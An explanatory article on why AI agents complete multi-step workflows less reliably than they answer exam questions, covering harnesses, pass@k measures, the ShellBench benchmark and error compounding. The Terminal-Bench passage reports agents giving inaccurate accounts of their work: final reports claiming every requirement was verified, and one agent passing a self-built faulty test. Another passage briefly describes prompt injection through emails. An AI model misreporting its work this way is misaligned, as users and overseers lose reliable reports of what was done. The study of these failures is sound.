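# Why language models answer questions well but do not reliably complete multi-step tasks

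## What changes when a model must finish a task instead of answering a question

Developers train a language model to continue text. It can answer questions and, when connected to other software, choose actions such as searching a mailbox or changing a database record. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it acts through such software, receives the result and chooses its next action. People use agents for workflows, which are tasks that change something in the world through steps that depend on one another, such as paying an invoice or booking a room.

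As of late 2026, the strongest models correctly answer most questions on exams that specialists wrote to be hard. Agents built on the same models are less reliable at ordinary multi-step work. They often leave part of a task undone, or complete it on one attempt and fail on the next. The causes include small errors that accumulate, requirements the agent loses track of, variation between runs, permissions that are too broad or too narrow, and hostile text in the material the agent reads.

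### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open a file or send money. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, manages its input and determines when it stops. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw are harnesses, and one model can run in several of them. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on everyday errands, compared twelve models across five harnesses.

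A tool call is a request from the model to outside software. The harness first gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name and a description of the details it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in those details. The harness detects the request, carries it out and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model receives as input and consists of instructions, earlier steps and tool results. The model then runs again on the longer context.

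A model asked to "pay this month's freight invoice from my email" starts by reading the request and the list of tools, and chooses to search the mailbox. The harness runs the search and adds the four messages it finds to the context. On the second pass, the model reads the whole context and chooses to open one of the messages. The loop continues until the model writes a message with no tool call, or until the harness reaches a limit on time or cost. Unless someone has built in a check, nothing in the loop tests whether the task is done, so a message with no tool call ends the run even if the invoice hasn't been paid.

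The context is also most of the model's memory. Its size is limited, so in a long task the harness has to shorten it, often by replacing older steps with a summary. The web page *Humanity's Last Exam* says that when Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model on that exam, the harness condensed the context every 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) and allowed 3 million tokens in total. If a summary omits a detail, the agent has to notice that it is missing and look it up again.

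An agent's score depends on both the model and its harness, and how much the harness matters varies by test. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with a different set-up, a "provider adapter", according to an EconoTimes report (2026). Koc and colleagues found much smaller differences between harnesses on everyday errands.

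### One invoice, ten steps

Suppose the user runs a small import business and it is early December. The carrier bills each month for the previous month's deliveries. On 1 December it sent an invoice for £4,180, and two days later it sent a corrected one for £3,860, because the first had charged for a pallet twice. The request is only eight words long, but completing it takes about ten steps.

1. Settle what the request means. "This month's invoice" could be the one that arrived in December or the one for December's deliveries, which does not exist yet. The writer of an exam question removes such doubts before the model sees it.
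2. Find the invoice. The carrier's messages sit among quotes, reminders and advertisements. A question usually brings its material with it, or asks for something the model learned in training.
3. Pick the current version. Both invoices look genuine, and the search may list the older one first. Someone who pastes an invoice into a chat window and asks for the total has already made this choice for the model.
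4. Check the sender and the bank details. The account number should match the one on file for the carrier, since a fraudster can send a good copy with a different number. A model that merely reads out the total of a forged invoice has not moved any money.
5. Match the invoice to the order. The agent opens the order and the delivery notes in a second program and compares dates, weights and rates. It has to carry figures from one system to the other without altering them, where a question would set them side by side.
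6. Check whether the business has already paid. The evidence may be in the bank record, in the ledger or in an email from the bookkeeper, and there may be none. The request does not mention this check. An exam question seldom turns on what somebody in the office did yesterday.
7. Get approval. The agent shows the user the payee, the account and the amount, and waits. A question-answering model does not need to judge when to stop and ask, because the person decides afterwards what to do with the answer.
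8. Pay. If the bank's page stalls, the agent must find out whether the transfer went through before it tries again. Giving the same answer twice costs nothing, while a second payment costs £3,860.
9. Record the payment against the right order and the right month. An answer is finished once the correct text exists. Here the payment can be right and the books still wrong.
10. Report what happened, including which invoice the agent set aside and why. A question-answering model has no actions of its own to describe, so it cannot misreport them.

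Current agents do make mistakes on the middle of this list. In one ShellBench task, on freight charges, a submission fails if it recommends a duplicate payment, gives an inflated or incorrect invoice total, or releases June's charges along with May's. Koc and colleagues report that 214 of 531 submissions (40.3%) failed for at least one of these errors. The submissions came from twelve models that varied widely in ability, and the agents only recommended payments, so the figure does not measure how often a leading agent would send money twice.

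### Where the difficulty comes from

On an exam, a wrong answer to one question doesn't affect the next. But if the agent picks the £4,180 invoice, the mistake carries into every later step. It may request approval, pay and record the payment correctly, but for the wrong sum. The agent can recover, for instance when the order shows one pallet fewer than the invoice, but only if it treats the mismatch as a reason to go back.

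Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, divide what a task demands into knowledge, planning and execution. Knowledge is information about the types of steps and how to combine them. Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution is carrying them out. In their example, an agent booking a flight might plan to check the times, baggage allowance and airline reviews for each flight, apply any discounts, and then choose based on cost and travel time. At each step, the agent retrieves some information and combines it with what it has so far. A model could state this plan, or the ten steps above, perfectly and still make mistakes while carrying it out. Sinha and colleagues argue that other researchers have mistaken such failures of execution for failures to reason or plan. Short questions involve so little execution that they give little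 opportunity to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

Users also leave much of what they want out of the request. When they ask for an invoice to be paid, they usually don't add "and do not pay it twice" or "use the business account". A new employee would know some of this from common practice and ask about the rest. An agent has to infer which expectations apply, because asking about every one could take the user as much effort as paying the invoice.

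A reader can normally reject an answer before it affects anything. An agent's action takes effect when the harness runs the tool call, and the user may learn of a mistake only afterwards, for example from a bank statement. Some mistakes are easy to repair, such as an unwanted draft or a wrong ledger entry. But money transferred to a stranger's account may never be recovered, and an email that discloses a customer's prices can't be undone. An approval prompt, which pauses the agent until a person allows an action, lets the user reject the action before it takes effect, but only at the points where someone has added a prompt. It also takes up the user's time, and it helps only if the user looks at what it shows.

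An agent that pays invoices needs to read the mailbox, open the order system and send payments. The access it needs to pay the right invoice usually also lets it pay a wrong one. Anyone with the address can email the mailbox, and that text enters the same context as the user's instructions. This allows prompt injection, in which text in an email makes the agent follow someone other than its user. A model that answers a question without tools or outside documents faces neither problem.

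### What counts as success

Because two runs of the same agent can end differently, researchers often give it each task several times from the same starting state. Three measures are in common use. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts, and Pass^k is the share that it solves in every one of k attempts. Here is an invented record of four tasks with three attempts at each:

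| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the freight invoice | pass | fail | pass |
| Book a meeting room | pass | pass | pass |
| File an expense claim | fail | fail | pass |
| Move a delivery date | fail | fail | fail |

Six of the twelve attempts succeed, so Pass@1 is 50%. The agent solves three of the four tasks at least once, so Pass@3 is 75%. It solves only one task, the room booking, on all three attempts, so Pass^3 is 25%.

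If attempts at a single task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed is p^k. With p at 0.9 and three attempts, these are 99.9% and 72.9%. Pass@k suits work in which it is easy to check the results and keep a good one, as when a programmer runs tests on several versions of a piece of code. It suits the invoice task badly because a failed attempt may already have sent the wrong sum. A business that hands over one invoice a month wants twelve successes in a row each year, and at 0.9 per invoice the chance of that is about 28%.

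These measures do not define what counts as a pass. ShellBench uses all-or-nothing grading, which counts a task as done only if the agent meets every requirement. Suppose that the freight invoice task in the table has five requirements: the right invoice, the right amount, a single payment, a correct ledger entry and an accurate report. The first and third attempts meet all five, and the second misses only the ledger entry. The agent earns 14 of 15 points, or 93%, with partial credit, but passes two of three attempts with all-or-nothing grading. The stricter figure is closer to how often the user could have left the work as it was, but it doesn't show how serious a failure is, because a missing ledger entry counts the same as £4,180 paid on the wrong invoice.

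### Exam scores beside errand scores

The web page *Humanity's Last Exam* lists a score of 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview with tools. The exam has 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions across dozens of subjects. Each has a known solution that is easy to verify but can't be found with a quick internet search, according to *All evaluations*, a guide to such tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, passed 61.9% of its attempts at ShellBench's everyday tasks.

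The difference between the two scores does not measure how much worse a model does when it has to act, because the scores belong to different models and use different scales. The first counts correct answers, while the second counts attempts that met every requirement. Both also depend on how the tests were designed. The exam's makers chose questions at the edge of expert knowledge, and an easier set would have raised the first score without any change in the model. The second score would rise if the graders dropped a requirement or two. Still, the scores show that one Claude model could already answer most of a very hard exam, while a newer one still falls short on nearly four in ten attempts at the kind of errands people give to assistants.

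Having tools does not by itself turn answering a question into completing a task. *Humanity's Last Exam* records that Claude Mythos Preview's score rose from 56.8% to 64.7% when Anthropic tested it with web search, page fetching and code execution. A model that takes the exam this way is already working in an agent loop, but its searches don't change its environment, and the grader looks for one correct answer at the end.

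Length alone does not explain the gap either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before its release, the model behind Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it out so that a computer can check each step. That is far more work than handling an invoice, but a proof checker rejects a bad step, so the model can try again. A bank gives no such warning when it accepts a valid payment to the wrong account.

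Fable 5.2 also has plenty of room to improve on other tests of work. In the launch comparison reported by Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, it scored 51.4% on a business automation test, behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's general index of capabilities.

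## Everyday errands in a cluttered workspace: ShellBench

The OpenClaw Foundation and its partners released ShellBench on 24 November 2026. Its tasks resemble the freight invoice example. An agent receives a short request and a folder of someone's files, and has to produce a finished piece of work, such as a note, a reply to a clinic or a reconciled list of charges.

### From ten million requests to a hundred tasks

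Koc and colleagues started with 10,456,576 anonymised requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share for research. They grouped similar requests automatically and took the 250 largest groups. OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol read 100 requests from each group, found 233 groups coherent and wrote a short scenario for each of these. Independent developers then turned scenarios into tasks, inventing the files and applications that a user in that situation might have. Two people checked every workspace, and two senior reviewers both had to accept every finished task.

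Ninety of the 100 tasks come with a written list of yes-or-no criteria. Their requests have a median length of 43 words, and their workspaces have a median of 188 files, including emails, calendar exports, chat logs, receipts and saved web pages. Most tasks contain some complication, such as an outdated record or two accounts with similar names, and some workspaces contain phishing emails. Of the 721 criteria, 340 concern correctness and 381 concern safety, such as keeping private information out of a reply. GPT-6.1 Sol, in a separate role as judge, opens the agent's files and grades one criterion at a time. Grading is all-or-nothing. The other ten tasks have their own code tests.

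Twelve models attempted every task in five harnesses, except that one model did not run in one harness, which left 59 pairings of model and harness. In each pairing, the model made three attempts at each task at each of three levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it acts. This gave 531 attempts per task and 53,100 in all.

| Model | Developer | Pass@1 | Pass^3 | Runs that failed a safety criterion |
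|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.5% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 61.9% | 47.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 61.4% | 45.8% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 58.7% | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 47.4% | 26.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 47.0% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | Meta | 39.7% | 21.3% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 39.7% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
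| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 37.9% | 18.5% | 16.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 35.4% | 19.4% | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 21.1% | 7.5% | 24.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 18.8% | 8.5% | 20.6% |

The order of the top three means little, since a gap of 1.1 points is about as much as scores ordinarily vary between repeated runs. Their prices differ far more. An attempt costs an estimated $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra.

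More reasoning helped the mid-ranked models most. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, rose from 29.8% at its lowest effort to 48.9% at its highest. The three leaders gained only 2.9 to 4.2 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon lost 4.1. GPT-6 Astra still failed more than a third of its attempts at its highest setting, so more reasoning does not fix most of the leading models' failures on these errands.

### One dinner, nine criteria

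In one of the tasks that Koc and colleagues marked for public release, the user wants one restaurant for Zainab and three friends that evening. The workspace has 180 files, and the agent must write a short note that gives the choice, rules out the near-misses and names the files that support the decision on budget and timing.

Zainab has saved pages for five places. A page from May lists Marlowe Bistro as open until ten, but the restaurant emailed that afternoon to say a private party had booked it. Baan Thai has two branches. The Bloomsbury kitchen uses shrimp paste and sesame oil, which two guests can't eat, and the free table is at the Battersea branch, too far for someone who has to be back online by 8.45. Cicoria costs £38 a head, or about £43 with the 13.5% service charge, while the group usually spends £35 to £38 in total per person. That leaves Kesar Kitchen, where Zainab has a confirmed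 table, a note of both allergies on the booking and a valid voucher.

Agents correctly chose Kesar Kitchen in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts (28.6%) met all nine criteria. Another 331 failed only the criterion that the note name five sources: the group chat, Zainab's calendar, the record of past dinners, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers.

The user asked for the files and would have a use for them, so it is fair to fail a correct recommendation over its references, even if that seems harsh. The folder contains an outdated web page and a confusing pair of branches, so Zainab may want to check the choice, and with the file names that would take a minute.

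It is less clear whether the user asked for all five files. The request was for "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call", which a sensible assistant might take to mean the two or three that settled the matter. Koc and colleagues reproduce one failed attempt in which Claude Opus 5.5 left out two of the required sources. A note that names no files plainly falls short of the request, but the failing grade for a note that names three of the five depends on how the task's writer understood "decisive".

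ShellBench has 87 criteria that demand sources, spread over 77 tasks. When Koc and colleagues rescored the benchmark without them, GPT-6 Astra went from 62.5% to 70.5% and GPT-6 Luna from 18.8% to 31.9%, so the demand for sources accounts for about a fifth of Astra's failures. When they also dropped the criteria on outdated information, no model moved more than one place in the ranking, and Astra, the best model, reached 74.7%, still failing a quarter of its attempts. This second change is too generous, because relying on an expired voucher or last month's timetable is a real mistake.

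### Information found and then left out

The agents had probably already read the information missing from their dinner notes, since they could hardly have picked the right restaurant without it. The same thing seems to happen across the benchmark. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of failures involved leaving information out, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. This means that in about 44% of all failures, the agent had the missing information but did not pass it on. These figures are best treated as approximate. They do not appear in Koc and colleagues' paper and may come from an earlier set of results, since Rubio-Licht counts thirteen tested models and the paper has twelve.

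Better search would not fix this kind of failure. By the time an agent writes its note, the context holds the original request and many opened files. The model has to turn from the question it has been working on (which restaurant?) to everything else the user wanted. It has read each requirement at least once, but has to apply all of them together at the end.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) documents one such omission. The benchmark has 300 work tasks, and code rather than an AI judge checks the finished files. In one task, the agent collects documents from participants. One participant had sent a revised CV, and their earlier declaration was still valid. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in the Hermes harness, received the details of both attachments but downloaded only the CV. It then recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant a needless reminder. Later it checked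 the files it had saved and correctly found them in order. The register, archive and reminder were consistent with one another but wrong about the declaration. The same model in the Goose harness kept both documents.

A final check can miss an omission because the agent checks only what it has produced. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 45 tasks that Kimi K3 failed on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line problems. In 35 of them the agent ended with a final report, and each time it claimed to have verified all the requirements. One task was to design a simulated games console whose picture had to match a reference exactly. The agent had no copy of the reference, so it built its own test. When a small mismatch remained, it compared two different frames and took the resulting zero mismatch as success. The harness then prompted it to check again, and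 it spent seven more turns on the same faulty test. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

Simply telling an agent to double-check therefore offers limited protection. Listing the requirements at the start and checking the finished work against each one would be more promising for catching omissions like those in the dinner notes, though neither ShellBench nor Harness-Bench tests this.

### Three attempts at the same task

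GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. In three tries at each task, it solved 75.1% of tasks at least once (Pass@3) and 48.8% all three times (Pass^3). The last two figures are different counts of the same attempts, although Rubio-Licht describes them as a fall from 75% to 49% when the test was repeated.

We can judge how bad 48.8% is by working out what would happen if every task were equally hard and Astra had a 62.5% chance of passing on each attempt. Its chance of passing at least once in three attempts would be 1 − 0.375³, and its chance of passing all three would be 0.625³.

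| Result over three attempts | If every task were equally hard | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all three | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| Passes one or two | 70.3% | 26.3% |
| Passes none | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| Passes at least once | 94.7% | 75.1% |

Astra passes all three attempts at a task twice as often as it would if all tasks were equally difficult, and fails all three nearly five times as often. Much of the failure comes from particular tasks that the agent repeatedly gets wrong. For example, in a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, an agent might always pass 42, always fail 22 and have a 57% chance of passing each of the other 36 on any attempt. It would pass 62.5% of single attempts, solve 75.1% of tasks at least once and solve 48.7% every time, which is almost exactly Astra's record. Other mixes would also match that record, but they must all include many tasks that the agent nearly always passes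 and many that it nearly always fails.

The published figures also show how much a second try helps. For the averages to agree, Astra must have passed exactly two of three attempts on 14.8% of tasks and exactly one on 11.5%. Two of the three attempts, chosen at random, therefore both pass 48.8% + 14.8%/3, or 53.7%, of the time. Dividing by 62.5% shows that after one pass, another attempt at the same task passes about 86% of the time. After one failure, another attempt passes only about 23% of the time, so a user who simply reruns an agent after it fails will usually see it fail again.

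These numbers are averages over five harnesses and three effort levels, and the three attempts at a task use the same settings. Some of the concentration will come from harnesses that suit a model badly on certain tasks, and some from criteria that nearly every agent misses, like the five sources in the dinner task. Models with similar scores can also differ in how consistently they succeed. Claude Opus 5.5 passes fewer single attempts than Muse Wonder Full (47.0% against 47.4%) but solves more tasks in all three attempts (29.4% against 26.0%).

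### Correct work that breaks a safety rule

Of the 53,100 runs, 15.7% failed at least one safety criterion. Most of those runs also failed a correctness criterion, but of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) still failed a safety criterion. A grader who checked only correctness would have passed those 2,589 runs.

In the freight task, where two in five submissions failed on the payment advice, 96 of 531 also broke a separate rule against exposing private accounts of damage to goods. The rule allowed case numbers and amounts. In another task, the agent writes to a clinic about an appointment. A private entry in the user's calendar helps it choose a suitable time, but mentioning that entry in the reply breaks a safety rule. The agent has to use the entry without revealing it, while both the entry and the reply pass through the same context. In the same task, 86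 of 531 submissions offered a time that clashed with a work commitment or a family drop-off or pickup.

An agent can fail ShellBench's safety criteria through what it does or what it leaves out. In the tasks marked for release, the safety rule that agents broke most often requires a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, and 422 of 531 submissions failed it. An agent could fail by arranging a work call over the pickup or by never mentioning the pickup. Koc and colleagues judge that silence is enough to fail six of the ten safety criteria that agents broke most often in that subset, so for these six the safety score partly measures completeness again. Runs that produce no files also fail every criterion, and only such runs failed 170 of the 362 safety criteria.

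The 15.7% is best read as a rate of broken rules, some trivial and some serious, rather than an estimate of how often an agent would harm its user. The freight failures deserve more weight than the average because they involve money and an agent with payment access could act on its own bad advice.

### The judge and the builders

To check how often people agreed with the AI judge, Koc and colleagues had annotators grade 290 decisions on single criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts. The annotators produced usable verdicts for 278, and the judge agreed with 89.9% of them. It was too strict more often than too lenient. People overturned 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes. On safety, they upheld only 10 of its 17 fails. The sample is small, but it suggests that the judge may report safety failures where a person would see none.

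Agreement on single criteria is also weak evidence that the judge grades whole tasks correctly. Suppose a task has eight criteria and the judge passes all of them. If 6% of its passes are wrong and the errors fall at random, all eight verdicts would be right only about 61% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since wrong passes are likely to cluster in weak submissions, but it is unknown because people did not grade whole submissions. In a separate check, the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, therefore concedes that some of the variation between attempts may come from the judge. Such random errors would make agents look less consistent than they are, but would not explain why agents fail the same tasks three times in a row.

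GPT-6.1 Sol, the judge, was also one of the models tested, and it finished third, 1.1 points behind the leader. It had also helped to select the scenarios, and reviewers used trial runs by Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 when they considered whether tasks were fair and hard enough. Using Sol as the judge might favour it, if it gives higher scores to answers written in its own style. The trial runs might count against both models, if reviewers dropped tasks that were easy for the two. Koc and colleagues report no test for either effect, which is another reason to ignore the order of the top three.

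Six of the authors, including those from Hugging Face and NVIDIA, maintain OpenClaw, one of the five harnesses tested. The others work at Red Hat, at two universities and at Parsewave, a company that makes training tasks for AI laboratories. Amazon Web Services paid for the computing. The OpenClaw maintainers had an interest in their own product's result, but the published findings seem to benefit them little. OpenClaw came first among the harnesses by a hundredth of a point, fell to fourth without the source and stale-information criteria, and was the slowest and, on average, the most expensive of the five. A more practical limit is that outsiders can check only part of the work, because only 20 of the 100 tasks are due for release and the original requests will stay private.

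### How much the harness matters

On ShellBench, the harness made little difference on average. Averaged over the eleven models that ran in all five harnesses, scores ranged from 42.9% with Claude Code to 45.2% with OpenClaw. Koc and colleagues attribute 95.7% of the variation in scores between model-harness pairings to the model and 0.36% to the harness. The model's share is so large partly because the models range from very weak to very strong. Among the five best models, the model accounts for 65.6% of the variation and the harness for 16.5%.

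Liu and Han (2026), at Shandong University, reached a similar result on software repairs in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models through three harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and reran unchanged set-ups to see how much scores vary on their own. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. Their results also show that a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger task set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run, but in the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode. That gap was statistically significant in the second run alone, but not when they pooled the two runs.

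Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points across harnesses, mostly within the noise, while tokens used per solved task differed about 40-fold. A Berkeley study described by Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost*, also found small changes in pass rates but large changes in cost.

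Other studies found very different results. On 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 scored 57% in the OpenHands harness and 30% in Pi. GPT-6 Astra scored 49% in OpenHands and 60% in Pi, so the choice of harness determined which model scored higher. Yao and colleagues compared seven harnesses and found that the gap between the best and worst was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models and 39.2 points for a tenth, Qwen3.8-27B. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), a coding benchmark, one harness trailed the best by 10.3 points with one model and by 2.1 with another.

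Noise can explain some of the disagreement. Both Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues counted only one run per task in each pairing. Chance could plausibly produce Astra's 11-point gain, which is seven tasks out of 63, but would seldom produce Claude's 27-point loss, which is seventeen tasks. Differences in adapters, the code that links a harness to a benchmark, explain some more. Liu and Han point out that one harness in the Claw-SWE-Bench study scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one.

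Averages also hide large effects in opposite directions. Liu and Han found no harness that led across models, yet OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Similarly, in ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but lost to it by 7.6 in Claude Code. The harness matters little on average across many models, but it can matter a lot for the particular model and harness a user has installed.

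The causes that researchers have traced are often mundane. OpenCode did not continue a response that had hit the length limit. With Qwen3.8-27B, 34 runs on the larger task set ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Li and colleagues describe Kimi K3 making the same mistake in two harnesses, Pi and openJiuwen. Asked to move some text in an image, it started an image editor with a command that left the editor waiting for input forever. Pi sets no time limit on commands by default, so the model received no further output and the run expired after 40 minutes. In openJiuwen, the command timed out after 300 seconds, and the model saw the error, worked out the cause and passed the task.

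In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded over 52,168 runs whether an agent solved the task and, separately, whether it ended normally and handed over something that could be graded. The harness that did best on one measure was not always best on the other. Hung commands and cut-off responses are failures to finish, and they are more likely to occur in long, hard tasks. Terminal-Bench 4 allows eight hours for a task, while the median ShellBench run lasted between 1.3 minutes in Pi and 2.9 minutes in OpenClaw. Stronger models may also be better at working around a poor harness, since Yao and colleagues found that higher-scoring models varied less from one harness to another.

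ShellBench's tables support this explanation for some models. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54.6% in Pi and 54.1% in Claude Code, against 60.0% to 63.7% in the other three harnesses. About 13% of its runs in Pi and Claude Code left no files. Excluding those runs raises its scores to 63.3% and 62.3%, which eliminates the deficit. Excluding such runs also removes most of Muse Wonder Full's shortfall in Claude Code.

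The explanation does not fit OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also scored lowest in Claude Code, by at least 7 points, but they failed to produce any files in only about 1% of runs there. They made far more tool calls in Claude Code than in the other harnesses, and their work still failed. Koc and colleagues could not identify the cause because each harness has its own instructions, tools and way of managing the context.

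## Adding numbers for a hundred turns: how small errors accumulate

The freight invoice took about ten steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete all ten without a mistake about 90% of the time, and fifty such steps about 61% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent repairs none of them. Under those assumptions, if each step succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability p^n.

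The same relation gives the length n of a task that an agent completes with probability s. Solving p^n = s for n gives n = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Success per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Length completed with 50% probability | Length completed with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps | 1 step |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps | 105 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps |

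An error rate of 1% would be excellent on an exam, but over fifty steps it causes about two in five attempts to fail. More encouragingly, the table also shows that raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, which would barely change an exam score, lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues point out that exam scores can therefore level off while time horizons (the lengths of task that agents complete with a stated probability) keep growing exponentially.

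### LeCun's argument that errors must compound

A language model writes one token at a time. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024) assumed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. LeCun called this problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

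Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun has acknowledged at least the second, since a version of the slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* includes the words "assuming independence of errors".

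With an error rate of 1% per token, half of all answers would go wrong within about 70 tokens, or a few sentences. Models often write much longer correct answers, so either the error rate per token is tiny or some of the assumptions are false. Researchers have tested the assumptions by giving models long series of easy steps.

### Keeping a running sum

In September 2025, Sinha and colleagues published an experiment in which a model's errors could not come from poor planning or missing knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. Each turn supplies one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. Each word determines the next step, and the dictionary stays in the context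 throughout.

The main test covered seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to reply with only the total and no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its error rate were constant, its accuracy would be at most 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy at the start.

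Accuracy fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, giving a model credit for adding correctly to a total that was already wrong, and these scores fell too. The difficulty lay in carrying the total forward while doing something else. The models remained almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two new ones. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to add a given number to their own running total, and faster when they also had to look the number up.

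### Wrong answers in the context

The decline has two likely causes. The context grows with every turn, and models tend to be less accurate with long contexts. The context also fills with the model's own mistakes, which may make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning.

To separate the effect of context length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones, choosing what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier replies were correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. Adding errors did not change that length, so any further decline had to come from the errors. Accuracy fell even without errors, and it fell steadily further as the share of errors rose.

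This may be because developers train models to produce likely continuations of text, and after a column of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. The same tendency is useful when a user gives the model good examples.

Larger models kept the sum correct for many more turns. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct. But they still showed self-conditioning, getting worse as Sinha and colleagues added errors to that history.

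Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did not affect them. Prompting an ordinary model to think step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

Asking Gemma3 models to recheck their totals helped at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their performance then declined sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting all but the latest turns from the context worked better. That is possible in this task because the only earlier information the model needs is the last total, but an agent paying an invoice may still need an email that it read twenty steps earlier.

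Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even very large models failed on lists of more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the p^n formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 additions and Claude's to one in about 1,900, so a short test would probably show no errors from either model.

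The effect of self-conditioning on ordinary agent work is less certain. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on WebShop, a shopping simulation, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. These shares are rough, because an agent may also repeat a mistake when it can't find a better approach.

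### Later measurements

These results describe models from 2025, some of which were small even for that year. More recent tests confirm that accuracy can change during a task, but how it changes depends on what the model has to remember.

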